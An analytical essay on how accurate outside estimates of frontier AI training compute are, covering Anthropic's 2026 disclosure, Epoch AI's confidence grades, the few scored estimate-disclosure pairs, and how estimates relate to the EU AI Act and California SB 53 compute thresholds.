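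The word "most" still implies something about the Opus models, which are larger than the Sonnet models and smaller than Mythos and Fable. Anthropic released at least five of them in 2026 (versions 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5.0 and 5.5), and Kaplan's charts show four released Mythos and Fable models. If all nine had taken more than 1e26 FLOP, Anthropic would have had to release at least ten Haiku and Sonnet models in the same year for the statement to be true. So some of the Opus models were probably below the limit. Nesov thought these were versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. (Version 4.5 came out in November 2025, so the statement doesn't cover it directly.)

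### Nesov's guess for the Opus 4 models

Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4 models with 3e26 operations in 8-bit format. He links the guess to his earlier LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. If those models are among those that used fewer than 1e26 operations, the guess was too high by a factor of more than 3.

That factor assumes Anthropic counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, and the company hasn't said whether it does. If it counts an 8-bit operation as half, the disclosure would show only that Nesov's guess was too high by a factor of more than 1.5. The guess covered only pretraining, while the limit also includes reinforcement learning, so the difference in scope can't explain the error.

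Nesov revised the guess within about a day, in a reply to backslashN. The totals and token counts below follow from his other numbers by operation counting.

| Assumption | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
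| Hardware for the training run | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Utilization when serving customers | 60% to 70% | about 40% |
| Training compute | 3.0e26 FLOP | 7.3e25 FLOP |

The utilization in the table is for the chips that run the finished model for customers, not the ones that trained it. Utilization matters because Nesov infers a model's size partly from its price. The cost of producing a token rises with the number of active parameters and falls as utilization rises. At 40% utilization, a model with 450 billion active parameters costs roughly as much per token as one with 650 billion at 60% to 70%. Nesov could therefore lower the estimate of the model's size and still account for Anthropic's price.

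Nesov sets the number of tokens in proportion to the parameters, so cutting the parameters by a factor of 1.44 cuts the compute by a factor of 2.1. Halving the tokens per parameter accounts for the other factor of two in the fourfold reduction. Half as many chips running at half the speed also give a quarter of the compute in the same time. At 40% utilization, training either version would take a little under three months.

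An estimate of this kind can be internally consistent and still be wrong. Nesov's earlier numbers for price, hardware and model size fit together, and so do his new ones, though the totals differ by a factor of four. He needed Anthropic's own statement to choose between them because outside evidence did not settle which set was right.

The revised figure can't be scored for accuracy, because Nesov made it to fit the limit. It may still be too high. If "considerably less" means 2e25 FLOP for these models, the revised figure of 7.3e25 is 3.7 times the true value, and the original guess was 15 times the true value.

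Epoch's list of models above 1e25 FLOP dates from mid-2025, so it has no 2026 estimates to check. Its newest Claude estimates are 5.0e25 FLOP for Sonnet 4 and 1.5e26 for Opus 4. Epoch labels both Speculative and bases them mainly on scale: Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took 1e25 to 4e25, Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of it, and Opus 4 is larger again. Epoch gives a range of 5e25 to 2e26 for Opus 4, and if later Opus models took less than 1e26, the lower half of that range looks more likely. But Anthropic may have made the later models smaller or trained them more efficiently, so a limit of 1e26 on those models doesn't rule out 1.5e26 for Opus 4.

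### Are Mythos and Fable above the limit?

Estimates for Anthropic's largest models are much higher, and the disclosure doesn't contradict them. Nesov's earlier post estimated 1.3e27 FLOP for pretraining a leading 2026 model. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* reasoned from the memory of Google's newest AI chips that Mythos might have 10 trillion total parameters. The commenter thought the hardware could suit up to 1.2 trillion active parameters but considered 800 billion more likely. At the 120 tokens per parameter that Nesov originally used for Opus, pretraining would take 1.0e27 FLOP with 1.2 trillion active parameters and 4.6e26 FLOP with 800 billion.

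After the disclosure, Nesov also lowered his figures for these models. He now supposes that Fable 5 took about 3e26 FLOP in 16-bit format. For Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining the company has postponed to January 2027, he cut his estimate from 6e27 operations in 8-bit format to 1.5e27 in 16-bit format. Both reductions are about fourfold, as for Opus. It makes sense to correct the estimates together because Nesov had reached them all by similar reasoning, but the only direct evidence for the correction comes from the smaller models.

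Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times more, which suggests that it is about five times larger. If the comparison is with Opus, and if Opus took the 7.3e25 FLOP of Nesov's revised guess, then Mythos took 3.6e26 with the same amount of training data, or 1.8e27 with five times as much. Both figures are well above the 1e26 limit. But if Opus took less than 2e25, Mythos could have stayed below the limit with the same amount of data. The higher price might also reflect scarce chips or a higher profit margin.

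Pretraining losses don't settle the matter either. 机器之心 reports that Mythos Preview and Fable 5 both had a loss of 0.250, while Opus 5.5, released a few months later, had a loss of 0.243. A lower loss usually takes more compute if the training method stays the same. Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 benefited from an improved method, though he suspects that this model was also above the limit. Anthropic's three unreleased models of August, September and November 2026 had losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225, but the statement about compute doesn't apply to them because it covers only released models.

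It is also unclear how Anthropic counts models that share a pretraining run. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with further pretraining, and that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos's output. If a first release took 8e25 FLOP and further training added 4e25, the second release exceeds the limit only if Anthropic also counts the first run. It is similarly unclear whether a model that learned from a larger one should be counted with the larger model's compute, which may be many times its own.

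### Why better algorithms push estimates up

McCandlish and Kaplan both attribute the low totals to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that these now drive capabilities so strongly that one can learn much less about a model from its total training compute than from its pretraining loss. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above 1e26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes his explanation the same way.

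This would bias outside estimates upward because analysts use older models as their guide, which is also why benchmark imputation overestimates compute for efficient developers. Nesov thinks the methods that became available in 2026 were equivalent to about three times as much compute. If McCandlish is right that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, the bias should be larger for Anthropic than for most developers. However, IT之家 reports that he acknowledged Anthropic can't see its competitors' data.

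The size of the bias depends on the pace of progress, and measurements of that pace vary widely. An older study found that the pretraining compute needed for a given ability fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the compute needed, including later stages of training, fell 16- to 60-fold each year between 2023 and 2025. An analyst who relied on year-old models could therefore overestimate compute by a factor of 3 to 60. The upper figures probably overstate the problem for Claude, because they track the models that used the least compute to match an ability others already had. They also rely on Epoch's compute estimates, so errors in those estimates would distort the measured pace.

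Reinforcement learning adds to the bias in estimates from test scores. Between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the pretraining loss stayed the same while the score on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's models show the effect even more clearly. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than the reasoning model o3, but scored 137 on the same index against o3's 149. An analyst with only the scores would probably conclude that o3 used more pretraining compute, but the losses suggest the opposite. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in their public one, but this difference can't explain the gap between two OpenAI models.

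Estimates from spending and hardware go wrong for a different reason, which is that a single training run may use only a small share of a company's compute. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. At $2 an hour, that would cost $140 million, or about 1.4% of the quarter's spending. The rest can go to serving customers, running experiments and producing training data. Kaplan stresses that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

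An analyst who assumed that training runs grow as fast as the budget would therefore have greatly overestimated the compute used in 2026. Epoch's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was 3.6e25 FLOP, which would grow to 5.8e26 after two years if it quadrupled each year. Most of the 2026 models used less than a fifth of that.

The disclosure worried people who hope to control AI by monitoring large computer clusters. backslashN called it bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, and pointed to Plan A, a proposal that would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. Another user thought that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause couldn't last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3e26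 FLOP and the new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, he reasoned, a model of that level still takes 1e26 FLOP.

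## How often were estimates within a factor of two, three or ten?

Too few estimates can be checked to say how often they were within a factor of two, three or ten. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning is the only dated outside estimate that can be compared with a later disclosure of the same quantity. It was off by more than a factor of three and probably by less than ten. No such comparison exists for models whose developers kept both their size and their hardware secret. Nobody appears to have published a scoring of the whole record before, and someone with a better archive of old estimates could add to this count.

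### The count

The first row below is the scored pair. The second compares an estimate with a limit, so it stays out of the main count.

| Model | Estimator and date | Estimate (FLOP) | Disclosure | Factor error | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning only | Epoch AI, early 2025 | 6e23 | 147,000 H800-hours, or 1.8e23 FLOP at 35% utilization (September 2025) | 3.3, too high | Model size public, tokens unknown |
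| Claude Opus 4 models (limit only) | Nesov, before December 2026 | 3e26 | Under 1e26 FLOP for most Claude models of 2026 (December 2026) | More than 3 if the limit covers them, too high | Size and tokens both unknown |

The main count therefore includes only one estimate, for R1. It was off by a factor of 3.3, so it was within a factor of ten but not within two or three. With only one estimate, the median factor error is also 3.3.

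Even these results depend on the utilization of DeepSeek's chips, which DeepSeek didn't report for this stage. Epoch's estimate would be within a factor of three if utilization was above 38%, slightly higher than in V3's pretraining, and within a factor of two only if it was above 57%. It would be off by more than a factor of ten if utilization was below 11.5%. It is more certain that the estimate was too high, because it would have been 15% too high even if the chips had run at their full 16-bit speed the whole time.

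The result also depends on which quantity is scored. On R1's total training compute, the same estimate has a factor error of 1.1, and the count within a factor of two becomes one out of one. But about 94% of that total is V3's pretraining, for which DeepSeek had already published the inputs, so the score would mostly reflect simple multiplication.

The R1 pair belongs to the middle level of difficulty, where one important input was public and the estimator had to guess another. The easiest level has no pairs because developers who publish both inputs usually do so at launch, before anyone has made a forecast. The hardest level, which draws most of the interest in outside estimates, has none because the developers haven't published totals.

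We can learn almost nothing about a rate from a single case. A 95% confidence interval, which covers the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 0% to 97.5% for zero hits out of one, and from 2.5% to 100% for one hit out of one. Even with seven hits out of eight, the interval would run from about 47% to nearly 100%. It would take 36 hits without a miss to raise the bottom of the interval above 90%.

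### Adding the limit

With Nesov's guess for the Opus 4 models included, zero of two estimates were within a factor of three, and the interval narrows slightly, to between 0% and 84%. One or both were within a factor of ten, since Nesov's guess was that close only if the models took at least 3e25 FLOP. But if Anthropic counts each 8-bit operation as half an operation, his guess may have been within a factor of two.

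Both estimates were too high, but that is weak evidence that outsiders generally overestimate. The second was checked against an upper limit, which can only reveal overestimates. Developers may also be more willing to disclose when outsiders have overestimated their compute, because training a good model with little compute is something they can advertise. Sam McCandlish introduced Anthropic's limit by saying that people tend to overestimate the company's compute. However, developers also have incentives to publicize heavy use of compute. Elon Musk, for example, announced that Grok 3 had used ten times the compute of Grok 2.

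### Changes in Epoch's database

Epoch overwrites its estimates after a disclosure, so an old copy of the database might contain some that nobody has scored. One such copy is *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of Epoch's larger entries. It has no date but is probably from around March 2025. The newest of its 16 largest entries is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from late February 2025, and it doesn't include GPT-4.5, which came out three days later and would have ranked second.

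All 16 entries also appear in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 1e25 FLOP. None of the values changed by more than 3%, and rounding explains all the differences. The comparison adds no scored pairs and doesn't show that the estimates were right, because no developer of these models is known to have published a new total in those few months.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes closest to being a missed pair. The older copy quotes Dario Amodei's remark about the model's cost next to an estimate of 3.65e25 FLOP, which is still based on benchmark scores. The copy doesn't show whether Epoch made the estimate before the remark and saw no reason to change it, or made it afterwards. In either case, the remark was too vague to check the estimate against.

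A still older set of notes from Epoch AI has no compute figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Mistral Large 2. For GPT-4o, the note reads "Not known". By early 2025 all six had figures, five of them from benchmark scores alone. So the largest changes in the database came from Epoch adopting a new method. (Some of the blanks may only mean that Epoch had left imputed figures out of that particular table.)

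### Tests made after the fact

With so few scored pairs, the next best evidence comes from tests on models whose compute was already known. These tests measure how well a method works, but they can't show how well an analyst would have guessed the inputs beforehand.

| Test | Estimates | Within 2 | Within 3 | Within 10 | Median factor error | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored pairs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.3 | 1 |
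| Epoch's cross-validation of benchmark imputation | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 1.9 | 5 |
| Published chip-hours with 40% utilization assumed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.2 | 3 |

In the cross-validation, 57% of the seven estimates were within a factor of two (interval 18% to 90%), and 71% were within a factor of three (interval 29% to 96%). These intervals are too narrow because they treat the estimates as independent, although four of them are for Llama 3 models and one of those models appears twice.

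The chip-hour calculations were more accurate, as expected, because Meta and DeepSeek had published the hours. All four were within a factor of two, but with so few estimates, that result is compatible with a true rate as low as 40%.

Across the three rows, 8 of the 12 estimates were within a factor of two, but this total is misleading because adding more easy or hard cases would raise or lower it. The direction of the errors is slightly more informative, since nine of the 12 estimates were too high and both methods have known reasons to overestimate. Still, if each estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least nine of 12 would be too high by chance about 7% of the time.

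### Do the confidence grades hold?

About 90% of Epoch's entries should fall within the range their grade allows, but nobody can check this yet. The one estimate that has been compared with a disclosed figure had no grade, and developers haven't disclosed figures for the closed models whose estimates are graded.

Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) describes the accuracy of its data by listing the grades and their ranges. It says Confident records are accurate within a factor of 3 but omits the 90%. Epoch AI used the same wording in 2026 and added that its graphs mark Speculative models with a small question mark. Both pages state how accurate Epoch believes the data to be, but neither reports how many estimates fell within the stated ranges.

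The grades do make predictions that one could test. Suppose errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. Each grade's 90% range then determines how often estimates should fall within any other factor:

| Grade | Within 2 | Within 3 | Within 10 | Median factor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 70% | 90% | Over 99% | 1.6 |
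| Likely | 38% | 57% | 90% | 2.6 |
| Speculative | 26% | 40% | 73% | 4.1 |

Taken literally, a Speculative grade means the estimate is more likely than not to be off by more than a factor of three.

A few disclosures can't show that a range of a factor of 31 either way is too wide just by all falling inside it. If the range contains 90% of the true values, ten disclosures in a row would all fall inside it 35% of the time. It would take 29 in a row for that probability to drop below 5%, the usual threshold for treating luck as an implausible explanation.

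The size of the errors is more informative. Under the bell-curve assumption, a Speculative estimate has only a 26% chance of being within a factor of two, and three in a row would be that close less than 2% of the time. So three disclosures could be enough to show that the range is too wide, if all three estimates were within a factor of two and nobody had picked the cases for their accuracy.

*Compute-intensive models* estimates the compute of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro from benchmark scores, and grades all four estimates Speculative. When Epoch cross-validated the method on models with known compute, the largest error in seven estimates was a factor of 4.6. If errors were as large as the Speculative grade implies, all seven estimates would be that close only about 1% of the time, or about 4% if the test that removed the whole Llama 3 family counts once.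 The Likely grade fits these results better. But closed models may differ more in efficiency than the tested models, and Epoch may have been right to allow for that.

Some entries have two ranges that disagree. The Speculative grade gives GPT-4 a range of a factor of 31 in either direction, but the notes in *Compute-intensive models* say Epoch calculated a 90% interval of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP. That interval extends a factor of 2.6 below the estimate and 2.1 above it, which is narrower than the range for the Confident grade. The Speculative range may be wider because the grade also covers the size of the dataset, which Epoch took from secondhand reports and marked as speculative. If OpenAI announced that GPT-4 took 6e25 FLOP, that figure would be within the grade's range but outside the calculated interval, so anyone testing the estimates fairly has to choose which range to use in advance.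 The lower and upper bounds in DataHub's copy would be the better choice where Epoch has filled them in.

xAI's models have the opposite problem. The older copy grades Grok 2 and Grok 3 as Confident, which for Grok 3 means between 1.5e26 and 1.4e27 FLOP. Epoch based the Grok 3 estimate on the training time of a 100,000-chip cluster and on xAI's statements that Grok 2 took more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok 3 took around 15 times more than Grok 2. It based the Grok 2 estimate on comparisons with GPT-4 and Grok 3. The two Grok estimates therefore depend partly on each other and on the GPT-4 estimate, which is itself graded Speculative. Comparisons with GPT-4 can't justify a higher grade than that, though the evidence about the cluster may.

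The strangest label is on ByteDance's Doubao-pro, which the mid-2025 list marks "High-precision", apparently because the estimate came from multiplying parameters by tokens. Epoch estimated 2.5e25 FLOP from 500 billion parameters and 8.35 trillion tokens. The parameter count came from a post on a Chinese investment forum, which mentioned models with 500 billion and 800 billion parameters. For the tokens, Epoch started from a claim that ByteDance had about 500 terabytes of data and used only about 10% of it, then converted 50 terabytes into tokens. With 800 billion parameters and 20% of the data, the total would be 3.2 times as high. The older copy gives the same value but grades it Speculative, which seems right.

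### Does the record carry over to secret models?

Outsiders can check an estimate only if the developer discloses the compute it used, and the developers that disclose tend to be those whose models were easiest to estimate. This could make estimates look more accurate than they are. Suppose there are 100 open models and 100 closed ones, and estimators come within a factor of two for 90% of the open models and 40% of the closed ones. The true overall rate is 65%. But if developers later disclose the compute for 80 of the open models and only five of the closed ones, the expected score is 74 out of 85, or 87%.

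The real imbalance is at least that bad. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list contains 33 models above 1e25 FLOP and gives a compute figure for 25 of them. For eight of those 25, either the developer reported the total or Epoch multiplied parameters by tokens, and at least two of the eight figures rely on guessed parameter counts. The other 17 estimates came from benchmark scores, hardware, costs or comparisons with other models. None of the 17 can be checked against a later published total.

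Estimators also choose which models to estimate. According to Epoch AI, its database in October 2024 had 127 models with known compute above 1e23 FLOP and another 94 that had probably passed that level but lacked a confirmed figure. Those 94, which included Claude 3 and Sora, were more than 40% of the total. Omitting an estimate is sensible when there is nothing to base it on, but measuring the accuracy of published estimates then excludes the models for which a guess would have been least accurate.

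The estimates for models with undisclosed compute also depend on each other. Epoch derived some of them, including Grok 2's, by comparison with GPT-4, so if GPT-4 took twice as much compute as Epoch thinks, those figures should probably rise too. If OpenAI disclosed GPT-4's compute, that would test several estimates at once, but it would be closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

Even without any disclosure, the gap between two estimates for the same model shows how large the error must be at minimum. If the estimates differ by some factor, at least one of them must be off by the square root of that factor or more. Epoch's lowest and highest figures for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of 8.8, so at least one is off by a factor of at least 3.0. The estimates for GPT-4o differ by a factor of 2.6, so at least one is off by a factor of at least 1.6. The actual errors may be larger, and this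 method can't detect errors when estimators agree because they copied the same leak.

### Newer ways of training

Even if many estimates for 2023 and 2024 models proved accurate, estimates for 2026 models might be less accurate, because errors like the one in the R1 pair matter more as developers use a larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning.

Estimates for a distilled model, which is trained on the outputs of a larger one, also depend on whether they count the larger model's training compute. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch AI notes in its data that Flash "implicitly includes training compute of 1.5 Pro". Epoch puts Pro at 1.6e25 FLOP, so estimates for Flash with and without Pro's compute could be very far apart.

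Synthetic data, or training text written by a model, has a similar effect. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter. A model with 500 billion active parameters would therefore use 1e25 FLOP to write ten trillion tokens, about half of Epoch's figure for GPT-4, before the new model started training. Epoch has begun to track this compute. DataHub's March 2026 copy of Epoch's frontier model file has separate columns for post-training compute and for compute used in distillation or synthetic data generation. These columns help define what is counted, but someone still has to find the figures.

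Estimates based on the number of chips and training time can be off by a factor of two or more if an analyst guesses the wrong arithmetic precision. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov says he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably keep pretraining models they have already released and sell the result as a new version. Analysts often assume that a developer chooses the most efficient ratio of data to parameters. If Nesov is right, that ratio fits only some versions of a model, and later versions have seen much more data than their size suggests.

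There are good reasons to expect accuracy to be falling, but one scored pair isn't enough to establish a trend. The R1 estimate from 2025 and Nesov's guess for the Opus 4 models were both off by a factor of about three or more, but there are no comparable pairs from earlier years. OpenAI's 2018 estimates aren't comparable because the people who had built the systems confirmed most of them.

Coverage has become worse. Of the eight models without a figure in Epoch's mid-2025 list, five are language models that OpenAI and Google released between late 2024 and mid-2025: o1, o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch judged that all five had probably passed 1e25 FLOP, but didn't estimate by how much.

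### Loss curves, spending and new disclosures

But outsiders now have kinds of evidence they lacked in 2023. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's pretraining losses on November 22, and Anthropic followed twelve days later. Loss falls as pretraining compute rises, so in principle outsiders can estimate compute from loss.

The curves provide a test of one outside claim, Epoch AI's September 2025 argument that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with GPT-4.5 standing out as a larger model. We would expect this if Epoch was right. A later model should have benefited from better methods, so if its loss is worse, the most likely reason is that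 OpenAI used less compute to pretrain it. The comparison doesn't cover reinforcement learning and supports only the order of the two models, but it is still the best confirmation that any estimate for OpenAI's recent models has received.

Estimating FLOP from a loss is much harder. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and had nearly the same loss. If the compute needed for a given result fell threefold each year, as it did between 2012 and 2023 by one measurement, OpenAI could have reached that loss with about a twentieth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. An analyst who ignored better training methods would conclude that the two models had used about the same amount.

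The recent acceleration could also come from either larger training runs or better methods. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at OpenAI's losses for 13 models on a fixed set of data from the company's own code. The loss, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Anthropic attributes its own progress largely to better methods, and its limited compute gives outsiders some reason to believe it.

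The two companies' losses also can't be compared directly because, as Mowshowitz points out, they depend on the test data and on how each developer splits text into tokens. He also reports a worry that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in how it split text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That shouldn't affect the comparison of GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, since both came after the change. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of data.

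Data on spending and chips gives firmer numbers, but only for a whole company. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, the spending that You reports for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 would pay for about 70 training runs of 1e26 FLOP, so it is almost useless as an upper limit on a single run unless outsiders also know what share of the compute went to that run. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its internal risk assessment teams. If those evaluators could confirm the compute used to train even a few released models, the number of scored pairs would more than double, and the new pairs would be at the level of difficulty that currently has no scored pairs.

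## Can an estimate show which side of a legal threshold a model is on?

An outside estimate can usually show which side of a legal threshold a model is on if its training compute is far from the threshold, but not if it is within a factor of three. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 1e25 FLOP, and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, sets one at 1e26 FLOP. Many of the best-known closed models used an amount of compute close to one of these thresholds.

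### What the laws count

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. The developer then has extra duties and must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which under the Act's recitals includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

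The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data.

Under these rules, a model can exceed the threshold even if a perfectly accurate outside estimate of its training run falls below it. Suppose a developer uses a model with 100 billion active parameters to generate 15 trillion tokens of training text, then uses 8e24 FLOP for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Generating the text takes about 3e24 FLOP, so the EU total is 1.1e25 FLOP.

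Developers have to estimate their compute too. The European Commission (2025) covers this in an annex to its July guidelines. Developers can work from their hardware or from the model's architecture, but either way the result must be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. If a developer reports 9e24 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be as high as 1.17e25. Only a reported figure below about 7.7e24 or above 1.43e25 shows which side of the 1e25 threshold the model is on.

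Outside estimates rarely fall within the 30% margin without published inputs. In Epoch AI's cross-validation, two of the seven benchmark-based estimates did. Of the four estimates calculated from Meta's and DeepSeek's published chip-hours, three were within the margin, and the fourth, for Llama 3-70B, missed it by about one percentage point.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model can also take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For a company building on Grok-2, Epoch's estimate of 3.0e25 FLOP would put that threshold at 1e25 FLOP. If the estimate were three times too high, the threshold would be 3.3e24 FLOP. The guidelines provide substitute thresholds for companies that can't be expected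 to know or estimate the original model's training compute.

### From error to misclassification

A confidence range can be turned into a probability that the model is above a threshold. Assume again that errors follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, on a logarithmic scale. If the 90% range extends a factor of k in either direction, the standard deviation is:

s = log10(k) / 1.645

The number 1.645 appears because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its center. The chance that the true value exceeds the threshold is then:

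Φ(log10(estimate / threshold) / s)

Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1e25 FLOP, which is 2.1 times the EU threshold, and log10(2.1) is 0.322. With k = 3, s is 0.290, so the estimate is 1.11 standard deviations above the threshold and the chance that the true figure is also above it is 87%. The table gives the results for Epoch's three grades. Its second GPT-4.5 row uses the geometric mean of the range calculated from Epoch's hardware figures.

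| Model and estimate (FLOP) | Threshold | Confident (k = 3) | Likely (k = 10) | Speculative (k = 31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2.1e25 | 1e25 | 87% | 70% | 64% |
| GPT-4.5 from benchmark scores, 6.4e25 | 1e26 | 25% | 37% | 42% |
| GPT-4.5 from hardware, 2.6e26 | 1e26 | 92% | 75% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4, 1.5e26 | 1e26 | 73% | 61% | 58% |
| Grok 3, 4.6e26 | 1e26 | 99% | 86% | 77% |

Epoch is not consistent about how uncertain its GPT-4 estimate is, and the chance that the model is above 1e25 FLOP depends on which range one uses. Epoch's documentation gives the estimate as an example of the Speculative grade, which implies a 64% chance. Its list of models above 1e25 FLOP labels the same estimate "Low-precision", one step better than "Speculative" on that list. If that label corresponds to the Likely grade, the chance is 70%. The narrower interval that Epoch calculated for GPT-4, 8.2e24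 to 4.4e25 FLOP, implies a chance of about 90%.

The choice of method changes which side of the threshold GPT-4.5 falls on. Opus 4 is even harder to classify. Epoch's central estimate is above the 1e26 threshold, but its stated range of 5e25 to 2e26 extends a factor of two either side, which amounts to even odds that the model is over the threshold.

For 95% confidence that a model is above a threshold, the estimate has to be at least k times the threshold. At the EU threshold, that means 3e25 FLOP for a Confident estimate, 1e26 for a Likely one and 3.1e26 for a Speculative one. For the same confidence that a model is below a threshold, the estimate has to be lower than the threshold by the same factor. DeepSeek-V3 is clearly below California's threshold, because its estimate of about 3.3e24 FLOP is 30 times lower and DeepSeek published the model's inputs.

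The calculation also assumes that estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. Benchmark imputation tends to overestimate the compute that efficient developers use, which would make these probabilities too high. If the 2.1e25 estimate came from a method that typically overestimates by a factor of 1.5, the chance of exceeding 1e25 at k = 3 would fall from 87% to 69%.

In Epoch's cross-validation, five of the seven estimates fell on the correct side of the 1e25 FLOP threshold. The other two put Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B above it, when both were below. These were the two models closest to the threshold. The five correctly classified models were all at least a factor of three above or below it.

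### Epoch's list of models above 1e25 FLOP

Epoch AI built its mid-2025 list of 33 models by finding candidates and then estimating their compute. It reviewed releases from companies with enough hardware for training runs above 1e25 FLOP, then searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. Epoch described these three as known to be above that threshold, but only Inflection had published a total. If GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra was below it, part of the search relied on a false assumption.

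Six of the 25 listed figures are between 1.0e25 and 1.2e25 FLOP. For some, such as Huawei's Pangu Ultra, Epoch multiplied a parameter count by a dataset size, so the error may be small. But the figures for GLM-4, Mistral Large and Inflection-2.5 depend on guesses or assumptions. Even if all three figures deserved a Confident grade, each model would have only a 50% to 61% chance of being above the threshold.

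For the eight models with no compute figure, Epoch relied on the models' performance and their developers' resources. It included GPT-4.1 because it judged the model better than GPT-4.5 and because OpenAI had more hardware by then. It included OpenAI's o1 and o3 because they probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. It included Gemini 2.0 Pro by comparing it with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Epoch had inferred was above the threshold from benchmark scores.

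The case for the video models is weaker. Epoch included Sora and two versions of Google's Veo partly because people preferred Sora's and Veo 2's output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 1e25 FLOP. But a better model doesn't necessarily take more compute, as DeepSeek-V2 showed. Epoch separately estimated that Sora Turbo, a later version, took 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP, a range centered on the threshold.

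Epoch also identified 22 models that it thought were below 1e25 FLOP, though it couldn't rule out that they were above. If all 22 were above, the list would grow from 33 models to 55. The list is a reasonable guide to which models a regulator should ask about, but not a reliable count of the models that qualify.

### Forecasts of model counts

Forecasts of how many models will cross a threshold depend on the same estimates. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its projections for the start of 2027 ranged from about 10 in the conservative scenario to about 80 in the aggressive one.

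Epoch first projected the largest training run of each year from hardware spending, chip performance per dollar and training time. It then used the historical distribution of compute to estimate how much smaller the other models would be, so an error in the projected size of the largest run affects every other model. In the median scenario, the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, so if the projected runs were all twice their true size, the forecast would reach each count about five months early. The figure of 30 for the start of 2027 should then have been about 18.

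Nobody outside the companies can check this by counting the models. Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure suggests that Anthropic, at least, added fewer models than its spending would have implied.

Kumar and Manning forecast 45 to 148 models above 1e26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. They assumed that 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 would go to training models for public release, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. If companies shift compute to experiments and customers faster than that, the forecast will be too high. Epoch later found that final training runs took only a small share of three companies' research and development compute, which makes an overestimate a real possibility.

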